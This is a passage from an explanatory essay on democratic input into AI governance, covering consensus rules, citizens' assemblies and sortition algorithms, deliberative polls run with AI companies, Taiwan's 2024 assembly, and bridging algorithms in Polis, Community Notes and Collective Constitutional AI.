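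Tang gives a more encouraging example from Taiwan, where an AI system combined 44 discussion rooms' proposals on fraudulent advertisements into one package. Of the participants, 85% agreed with it and the other 15% said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature then supported it, and within a year impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94%. But few voters want more fraudulent advertisements, so agreement was probably easier to reach than it would be on superintelligence.

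Consensus isn't necessary for a rule to last. The US Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and survived the attempt to repeal it in 2017, by which time millions of people relied on it. AI rules might gain defenders in the same way, for example among auditing firms and companies that had already paid to comply.

Durability also does harm if the rule is wrong. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the example of a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s. It might have decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, and people could have cited that conclusion for decades. The usual remedy is a review date. Frazier's constitutions, for example, would last two years before a new Council could keep, amend or replace them. This makes a bad rule easier to remove, but it also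 lets opponents of a good rule reopen it at each review.

### Catching what experts miss

Experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. A diverse group should catch errors that a panel of experts would miss if its members compare what they notice, because people with different lives notice different things.

Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a plan. If their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five have the same blind spots, the chance stays at 30%.

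*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, the model's outputs were less biased than those of the model trained on Anthropic's own principles. However, ordinary people have direct experience of bias and much less basis for judging whether a model could escape its developers' control.

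The same arithmetic counts against giving every reviewer a veto. If each of the five also wrongly objects to about 5% of sound plans, independently of the others, together they will block about 23% of those plans. The IETF's rough consensus avoids this by requiring the group to answer objections without having to accept them. Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) pairs deliberation with majority rule. The argument from better judgement therefore supports diverse discussion and a duty to answer objections more than it supports agreement at the end. Pressure to agree can even lose the benefit of diversity, if the only person who noticed a flaw keeps quiet about it.

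### Who wins while people disagree

A consensus rule favours whichever side prefers the default. The British philosopher Brian Barry used the example of passengers in a railway compartment that the company had forgotten to label "smoking" or "no smoking". If smoking is forbidden unless everyone agrees to allow it, one objector can prevent it, but if smoking is allowed unless everyone agrees to ban it, one smoker can continue despite the others' objections.

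Suppose that opposition from 30% of the population is enough to prevent consensus on AI policy, and that in one country 65% want superintelligence prohibited and 35% want companies to build it. If the default is a ban, the ban stays, as the majority wants. If the default is continued development, the 35% can block a ban, and companies continue despite the majority's opposition.

If the opinions are reversed, so that 65% want superintelligence and 35% want a ban, the majority gets its way under a default of development. Under a default ban, the 35% can keep the prohibition for as long as they hold out. In both countries, the consensus rule changes the result only when a majority wants to leave the default, and it then lets a minority decide. That minority has little reason to compromise. A company that profits from the default only has to keep 30% of people opposed to change.

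The choice of default therefore needs its own justification. Supporters of a ban can point out that a country could lift it later but might not recover from a superintelligence that escaped human control. It makes sense to demand more agreement for a step that nobody can reverse. Delay also does irreversible harm, since people die waiting for treatments, but far less than extinction would. How far this justifies a ban depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which people also disagree about.

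A ban is also harder to keep as a default than it sounds. If only one country prohibits superintelligence, the world's default is still development, with different companies in the lead, and the problem of assurance returns.

Companies may develop superintelligence today because no prohibition is in force. The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration would require strong public support to lift a prohibition, but neither requires consensus to impose one. A legislature could impose it by ordinary majority. This difference is defensible if wrongly allowing development is as much worse than wrongly prohibiting it as the signatories believe. But requiring consensus for both steps would leave companies free to continue for as long as people disagreed.

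### Agreement that arrives too late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei worries that even the early actions now under way are at least a year behind. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, also observe that most institutions cannot keep up. Consensus requires broader agreement than a majority in Congress, so it will usually take longer to reach.

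Amodei's complaint applies mainly when development is allowed by default, because AI then keeps advancing while people talk. Under a ban, slow agreement postpones the benefits, but the public doesn't face more dangerous systems each year.

Landemore proposes consulting people quickly and then correcting the result. AI chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. People from around the world would then revise the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could ratify or replace the text. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users may not represent humanity and the models tend to understate how much people's moral views differ. A fast consultation can show what people think,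 but it is unlikely to win over a large group that is firmly opposed.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that citizens decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. When an incident occurs, experts would diagnose it and officials would respond. Citizens would afterwards judge whether the officials had kept within the agreed limits. This removes the need for agreement during a crisis, but the limits have to be set beforehand.

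Broad agreement could also speed up lawmaking. Amodei thinks measures such as testing models before release have common-sense appeal across the political spectrum, and he hopes a broad nonpartisan coalition will get them adopted much sooner than usual.

### Minorities under pressure to agree

A consensus rule protects only minorities large enough to block a decision. Smaller groups may face pressure to stop objecting so that everyone else can announce agreement.

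The American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people who already speak with authority. In studies of American juries, men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. Sanders warned that a demand for calm talk about the common good can make a justified complaint sound selfish or rude. She proposed giving more weight to testimony, in which people tell their own story without fitting it into a shared position. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that when a group looks for a common good, the privileged often define it, and everyone else has to put their own experience aside.

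The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further, arguing in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that every consensus excludes someone and reflects who held power when people reached it. She thinks democracy should instead let opponents fight as adversaries who accept each other's right to disagree. For example, a debate about whether superintelligence is "safe and controllable" could exclude people who think building it is immoral. Their objection falls outside that question, so a group could reach full agreement without ever discussing it.

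Many deliberative democrats have accepted part of this criticism. They now count stories and testimony as contributions to a discussion, and facilitators try to draw out people who say little. Deliberation can also aim for meta-consensus, in which people recognise each other's values as legitimate without giving up their own. The adversaries in Mouffe's theory need something similar, since they have to accept their opponents' right to fight. Landemore would report consultation results by region to keep differences visible, such as that between a Western emphasis on individual privacy and an African or Indian emphasis on development. These are good answers to the criticism, but they work by dropping the requirement that everyone agree on the outcome.

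The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on lotteries and deliberation itself, and argues for studying lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour instead. This matters in practice to a minority because a union or a church can keep pressing a claim for years after an assembly has disbanded.

### Agreement as a reason to wait

A company that opposes regulation could call for public agreement because it expects the public to disagree. So far, AI companies have relied more on the race with China, which Landemore and Tang call the "best excuse" for avoiding binding rules at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A consensus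 requirement would give companies a second, more democratic-sounding excuse.

A company can let the public vote on a decision and still keep control of it. Facebook (now Meta) once let users vote on some of its policies, but treated the result as binding only if 30% of them took part. Turnout fell far short of that, and Frazier cites the failed votes as evidence of the limits of company-run schemes. Frazier also warns of "participation washing", in which a company consults people for show. OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic inputs funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

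Advocates of public participation reply that outsiders can check how much power a company has handed over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's AI decisions are. Frazier's Council would tie the public's choice to federal contracts, so a lab that ignored it would lose money. A legislature can also remove most of the reward for stalling by putting safety rules into force first and letting the public process revise them later.

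## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies end in written recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey participants before and after discussion to see how their opinions change. Both select participants by lottery (sortition), usually adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 40 organisations running assemblies in over 25 countries, and credits two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Several of the largest exercises on AI have been deliberative polls.

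### Invitations and the lottery

Organisers begin by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people, though for a national assembly they may have to choose the municipalities first. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses data from Germany's assembly on nutrition to test ways of sending letters to only a few municipalities while keeping each one's share in line with its size.

Usually only 2% to 5% of people reply, and they differ from the rest. Suppose organisers send 10,000 letters in a country where 35% of adults have a degree, and 6% of graduates reply but only 2% of everyone else. The pool of volunteers will contain 210 graduates and 130 non-graduates. Graduates are then 62% of the pool, and a simple lottery would probably give them most of the seats.

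Quotas correct this. A panel of 40 that matches the country needs 14 graduates and 26 non-graduates, so each graduate in the pool has a 1 in 15 chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 1 in 5 chance. These unequal odds cancel out the difference in response rates, so in both groups 0.4% of the people who received a letter end up on the panel.

However, quotas only correct for traits that organisers measure. In this example, the 2% of non-graduates who answered the letter may trust institutions more than the other 98%, or care more about AI, so a panel could have the right number of non-graduates but not a typical group of them.

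Real panels have quotas for several traits, which makes it hard to find any group that satisfies them all. Older algorithms filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. They usually found a valid panel but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. In one pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but Flanigan and colleagues found that an older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less.

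Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses a lottery over complete panels that all meet the quotas. It maximizes the lowest chance of selection that any volunteer has. If several lotteries tie, it maximizes the second-lowest chance, and so on.

For example, say a two-seat panel needs one woman and one man, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. Thirteen people volunteer: four female graduates, four male graduates, four male non-graduates and one female non-graduate. A valid panel pairs either a female graduate with a male non-graduate (16 possible panels) or a male graduate with the female non-graduate (4 possible panels).

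| Volunteer | Chance if all 20 panels are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Each female graduate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Each male non-graduate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Each male graduate | 5% | 12.5% |
| The female non-graduate | 20% | 50% |

If all 20 panels are equally likely, each male graduate has only a 5% chance of being selected, because he appears in just one panel. LEXIMIN gives each type of pairing half the probability, which raises the lowest chance to 12.5%.

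A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, and searches for the panel whose addition would improve fairness most. It repeats this until no new panel would help, then draws one panel at random. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance of selection for any member rose to 2.6%.

The draw can also take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the result into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the chosen panel. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

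Volunteers can manipulate LEXIMIN by lying about themselves. In the small example, if one of the female graduates hid her degree, there would be two apparent female non-graduates with a 25% chance each, so she would double her own chance. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that this is possible because LEXIMIN raises low chances without regard for high ones. An alternative, Minimax, holds down the highest chances instead, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

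*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes spreading the lottery as evenly as possible over the valid panels. The odds then depend only on the quotas, which organisers already have to justify. In the example, this gives the 20-panel lottery, with the male graduates back at 5%. Organisers who find that unfair can first set each volunteer's chance of selection, then make the lottery as random as possible while keeping to those chances.

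A balanced panel can become unbalanced when members drop out, so organisers often select alternates. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose them.

### From the briefing to the vote

Members start with briefing materials that set out the issue and the arguments on each side. They then question experts and meet in small groups, each led by a facilitator, to discuss what they have heard. Software can do some of the facilitator's work. Stanford's online platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and helps each group settle on questions for the experts.

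Members need the most outside help with drafting, because a sensible idea may be unusable as law. At France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, members' proposals had to be in legal form before the President would take them up "without filter". According to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, six legal experts helped with the wording, and 19 technical advisers were also available. Such help makes a proposal easier to enact but gives the advisers some influence over it.

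At the end, members vote, usually on each recommendation separately. Some assemblies pass a recommendation by simple majority, while others require 70% or 80%. In an assembly of 100, an 80% rule lets 21 members block a recommendation, so it is closer to requiring consensus than a simple majority rule is.

Luck also matters when public support is near the threshold. If 65% of a country supports a proposal, a randomly drawn panel of 100 people has about a one in six chance of reaching 70% support, even if nobody on it changes their mind.

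### How a deliberative poll differs

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a role in constitutional changes in Mongolia, according to Democracy Technologies.

Participants in a deliberative poll answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss the options in small groups, question a panel of experts, and then answer the same survey again. They don't write recommendations or try to reach a common position. The result is a finding whether their opinions converge or remain split after a weekend of discussion.

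Opinions can also change because of the news, and people can answer differently the second time they are surveyed. Many deliberative polls therefore have a control group, whose members take both surveys but do not join the discussions. Organisers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change and treat the difference as the effect of taking part.

Subtracting the control group's change can greatly reduce the measured effect of deliberation. In October 2023, Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average support fell by 0.97 points on a ten-point scale, but support in the control group also fell by nearly 0.4. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) therefore attributes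 only about 0.6 points to the forum.

### Forums with AI companies

Meta's 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. The polling firm YouGov had interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and about 9% of them took part. Organisers weighted the answers to match each country's population. The table shows the share of participants who agreed with proposals before and after discussion.

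| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

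Participants came close to consensus on letting chatbots use past conversations if users are notified and have an option to delete. After discussion, only 5% to 9% in each country opposed this. Participants remained divided over letting chatbots give offensive answers if users know about it, which 51% of Spanish and American participants supported but only 42% of Germans did.

Participants also partly agreed on how often a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot. Hardly anyone thought it should never have to, but no other option won a majority in any country. A company could fairly claim public support for some form of disclosure, but not for any particular rule.

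Most opinions moved little compared with the control group's. Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons, 36 in each of the four countries, and 30 showed a statistically significant effect. Chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had eleven of the significant results and the United States had four, so a finding about how discussion changes minds in one country may not hold in another.

When Meta released the results, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) said that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too, and that Meta would hold a similar forum in more countries. Meta held that forum in October 2024, with 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The control group had 1,033 people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

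The subject in 2024 was AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Participants wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour, and preferred agents that ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They also thought people should know when an agent is detecting their emotions. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, adds that in several countries participants became much more positive about AI's benefits.

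A later forum included Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft alongside Meta. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a person's culture, as long as the agent asks instead of guessing from location or language. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

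These results are useful to a product team, but they concern the behaviour of chatbots and agents that companies had already decided to build. Stanford addressed the law more directly in October 2025 with a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the poll could detect only very large differences between Colorado and the country.

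### Taiwan's 2024 assembly

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a deliberative poll, which was called an assembly, on how large online platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information. A Taiwanese university, working with Stanford, held it on March 23, 2024. The ministry's report, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, describes the exercise.

Organisers sent 200,000 text messages and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. From the people who replied, they selected a group to match the population by age, gender and region. They separately recruited some people who worked in the digital industry. 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 small groups.

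The group did not match the wider population in education or work, although Tang, who was digital minister at the time, has called it "statistically the same as the wider polity". About 88% of the participants had at least a college degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for their job, while the organisers had aimed for 54%, to match the workforce.

Support for regulation mostly fell during the afternoon but remained high. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI fell from 90% to 86%, and support for suspending AI systems that break the standards fell from 90% to 84%. Support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content changed the most, dropping from 83% to 56%. The ministry concluded that people became more cautious as they learned how complicated the subject was.

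The assembly's opening question was whether to rely on self-regulation or government supervision. After discussion, 85% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for making information more reliable, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, although only one of them can have primary responsibility, so even this much agreement doesn't answer the opening question.

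The ministry's report is also hard to reconcile with Tang's account of a package that 85% supported and the other 15% could live with. The ministry reported support for each proposal separately, and counted anyone who rated it at least 6 out of 10 as a supporter. The rest were neutral, opposed or undecided, so these figures can't confirm that everyone else could live with the result.

The exercise seems to have had a political effect. On April 17, the ministry discussed the participants' concerns with international technology companies, which were positive about submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would require online platforms to keep fraudulent advertisements off their services and to label deepfakes of people in advertisements. Tang says that regulation of the advertisements became law two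 months after the assembly. But the cabinet had already proposed the draft when the ministry wrote its report, so the assembly may have helped an existing bill pass rather than prompted a new one.

### Taking the method global

An assembly for the whole world would have to bridge much larger differences. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and only 4 from the United States. That division is fair, but the US government might not feel much obligation to follow the result.

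The Global Citizens' Assembly has tried global deliberation on climate and food. It had finished its international sessions by spring 2026, according to notes from a planning workshop held by Connected by Data, a nonprofit that campaigns for public influence over data and AI. In 2024, Connected by Data ran a design project on how to do the same for AI. The Living Library lists the five options it produced:

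- asking citizens to assess what AI summits and scientific reviews produce
- a stand-alone worldwide assembly devoted to AI
- many separate dialogues held in different countries
- a process that uses technology to combine people's views
- adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects

The Citizens' Track, a campaign that grew out of this kind of work, combines several of these options. Its white paper came out on July 6, 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes that communities hold their own assemblies on AI and that global bodies create "docking points", places in official processes where officials hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. These processes could include the UN Dialogue or the AI summit due in Geneva in 2027. The University of Sheffield's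 *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the aim as two-way dialogue, which would require officials to respond as well as listen.

Docking points address a weakness of local assemblies: nobody with power over AI has to read their reports. They would also be cheaper than a permanent global assembly, and organisers could start before governments agree on anything. But officials can consider a recommendation and then ignore it. Docking points would have more force if officials had to publish a reply to each recommendation and explain any rejection.

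It would also be difficult to tell whether the assemblies agreed with each other. The campaign's case book covers more than 80 exercises on AI with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, so public deliberation on AI is practical in many places. But the exercises did not put one common question to a random sample of the world's population, so nobody can add up their results to get a global opinion. Shared materials would help, and in September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

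Some participants at the planning workshop worried that assemblies would mostly reach people who already had the interest, time and money to attend. Others worried that the word "citizen" excludes migrants and refugees. Several were sceptical of the UN and mentioned reports that it had censored critical speeches at earlier AI events.

### Who controls the process

Whoever sets the questions decides what the public can agree to. Meta chose the topic of its 2023 forum and the four participating countries, all of which have many Meta users. The twelve questions included whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should be able to use them for romance. None was about whether companies should build more capable models. Participants who opposed superintelligence could say so in the discussion, but no survey question recorded that view.

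Governments also narrow the question, though not always. At Taiwan's earlier *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, which covered AI's effects on society more broadly, one of the main concerns was whether workers or employers would gain from the labour AI saves. The four topics of the 2024 assembly did not include this question.

The briefing is harder to check than the question. Organisers usually ask outsiders to review it. Seven experts advised on Taiwan's briefing, and the reviewers for the 2025 industry forum included Indian academics and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Reviewers can catch false statements, but a briefing can also tilt the result by giving one option a more persuasive list of drawbacks.

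Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27 points in Taiwan. Participants may have learned something important, for example that scammers could use the disclosures to avoid detection. Or the materials may have contained a strong argument against disclosure and a weak reply. A control group can't distinguish these explanations because it only shows the effect of the event as a whole. Organisers could test them by giving randomly chosen groups briefings from different authors and comparing the results.

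France tried to address this problem by dividing control of its climate convention. The Prime Minister named two co-chairs from think tanks to lead a committee, and they appointed 13 other members from bodies such as unions, businesses and universities. Two more seats rotated among the citizens, and three separate guarantors reported on impartiality after every session. This arrangement offers much better protection than a single sponsor does, but the government still chose the co-chairs who appointed most of the committee.

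The organisation that funds a forum often interprets its results too. After the 2024 forum, Stanford's summary emphasised that participants valued transparency, consent and control, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making this clear. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", and adds that "personal superintelligence" is approaching. Meta's account isn't false, since it lists the safeguards people wanted, but discussing how an agent should remember their preferences does not mean that participants endorsed superintelligence.

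Landemore wants a global assembly to be independent of labs and governments, which would leave it with few large funders. Even the Citizens' Track got part of its seed funding from the Swiss foreign ministry.

Finally, facilitators can push people towards agreement. Tang describes a rule in Taiwan that required participants to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go forward. This encourages people to look for proposals others can accept, but it also puts pressure on anyone who holds out. If 15% of the population opposes an idea, only about 20% of tables would have no opponents (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). At the rest, the idea can advance only if someone changes their mind or gives in, and the organisers may not be able to tell which.

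A confidential survey after the discussion makes it easier to detect when participants gave in despite their objections, because they can still record those objections privately. In assemblies that end in a vote, a secret ballot can offer some of the same protection.

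## Online voting that looks for agreement across opposed groups

Online voting can include far more people than an assembly, and participants who never meet can't pressure each other into giving in. But an ordinary vote count favours whichever side turns out more voters. Polis, an open-source voting platform, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, address this by bridging, which means ranking a statement by its support among people who usually disagree rather than by its total support.

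Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people online what rules AI models should follow. Only Anthropic used Polis.

### How Polis finds agreement

Organisers have run thousands of conversations on Polis since its development began in 2012, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). An organiser writes a prompt and some opening statements ("seeds"). Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the designers' account of the platform, explains that leaving out replies makes it harder to drag a conversation off topic.

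The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

A conversation with 98 statements gives every participant a position in 98 dimensions, which nobody can picture. Principal component analysis reduces these to two, the direction along which participants' votes differ most and the direction that captures most of the remaining variation. Plotting each person on these two dimensions produces a map where people who voted alike end up close together. Those who cast few votes would bunch up in the middle, so the software multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements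 ÷ statements they voted on). Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they otherwise would.

A method called k-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one that separates people best.

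The software can now score each statement for group-informed consensus. For each group, it calculates (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2), an estimate of the chance that a random member agrees. It then multiplies these estimates together to get the score. The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimate at one half when nobody in it has voted, and stop a few early votes from making the estimate extreme.

Here is how this works for two statements in a conversation with groups of 80 and 20, if everyone votes:

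| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement Y ranks higher than X, even though ten fewer people support it, because 70% of each group agrees with Y and only 20% of the small group agrees with X. A small group that is united against a statement can keep its score low even if everyone else supports it. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, describes this scoring method as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

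The score can rank a statement that most of one group does not support above one with a majority in every group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people support. If 60% of each group supports it, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 30 supporters come from each group, the score rises to 3/7 × 1 ≈ 0.43, although most of the larger group does not support the statement. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its approval in the least favourable group, which gives 0.60 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Remesh's score is a better measure if consensus means that no large group is opposed.

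### Uber in Taiwan

Polis had its first large test in national policymaking in Taiwan in 2015. Civic technologists had set up a public consultation process called vTaiwan after the Sunflower Movement protests of 2014, and used it to discuss whether and how Uber should operate. They invited taxi and Uber drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach the general public. Nearly 2,000 people took part. After moderators removed unclear or repetitive comments and the software dropped people who cast few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 comments remained.

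Participants split into two groups, one for Uber and one against it. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, while the next dimension, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for only 6.2%. Both groups wanted Uber drivers to have liability insurance, and both thought Uber's arrival was a chance to improve transport in general.

Wording made a large difference to whether the groups agreed. People in the anti-Uber group tended to reject a claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could be better. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but agreed that regulation should be fair.

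vTaiwan followed the online vote with face-to-face discussion, and the results informed national policy on ride-sharing. But participants had agreed on conditions for Uber, such as insurance, without settling their dispute about Uber itself. A similar conversation about superintelligence might produce agreement on audits or liability while people remained just as divided over whether anyone should build it.

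### Community Notes

Volunteers on X write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The platform, then called Twitter, at first chose which notes to show by simple majority. It switched to a bridging algorithm on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta's version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads also requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree, as *Facebook Community Notes* explains.

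Community Notes does not sort people into groups. It uses matrix factorization, a technique from film recommendation systems, to predict how each rater will rate each note on a scale from 0 to 1:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the method, describes *i*ᵤ as the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ as the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. The last two terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and X publishes a note if its *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

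In a simple example, μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for every rater, and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If everyone in the first camp rates a note 1 and everyone in the second rates it 0, the formula requires 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0. This makes *f*ₙ 0.5 and *i*ₙ 0.2, which is too low for X to publish the note. Even if the first camp supplies 90 of every 100 ratings, raising the average to 0.9, the model still attributes the difference between the camps to viewpoint. A second note that averages 0.8 in both camps has an *f*ₙ of 0 and an *i*ₙ of 0.5, which is enough for publication.

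The second note would also need many ratings, because the fitting procedure pulls every *i*ₙ towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so the second note would reach 0.40 only after about 36 real ratings (0.5 × 36/45 = 0.40). This guards against flukes and low-effort coordinated support, but it delays good notes. Wojcik and colleagues preferred this trade-off because they cared more about keeping bad notes out than about publishing every good one.

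X measures viewpoint along a single dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking random patterns for real ones) and that X expects to add dimensions as its data grow. A single dimension could be a serious problem for AI policy, because if the main division among raters is between left and right, a statement might win agreement from both sides and still divide people who fear superintelligence from people who want it soon.

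### From public votes to rules for AI models

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in their 2023 test of a model trained on the public's principles. The participants, US adults selected to resemble the country's population, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two opinion groups, but they agreed on most statements.

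The organisers kept statements that both groups supported. They left out divisive ones, including rules that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights or individual rights ahead of the common good. They then combined similar statements by hand and rewrote them as principles for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and revise its own answers against a written list. For example, a statement that AI should be honest would become an instruction to choose the more honest of two answers. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in the list Anthropic's staff had written.

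Anthropic trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions and did about as well in language and mathematics. When people asked it about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the other model refused to answer.

Lower bias is a good result, but it doesn't measure whether the model did what participants had voted for. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each principle in its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, because the organisers dropped statements that divided the groups. But dropping them left the model without public guidance on the questions where people most needed a decision.

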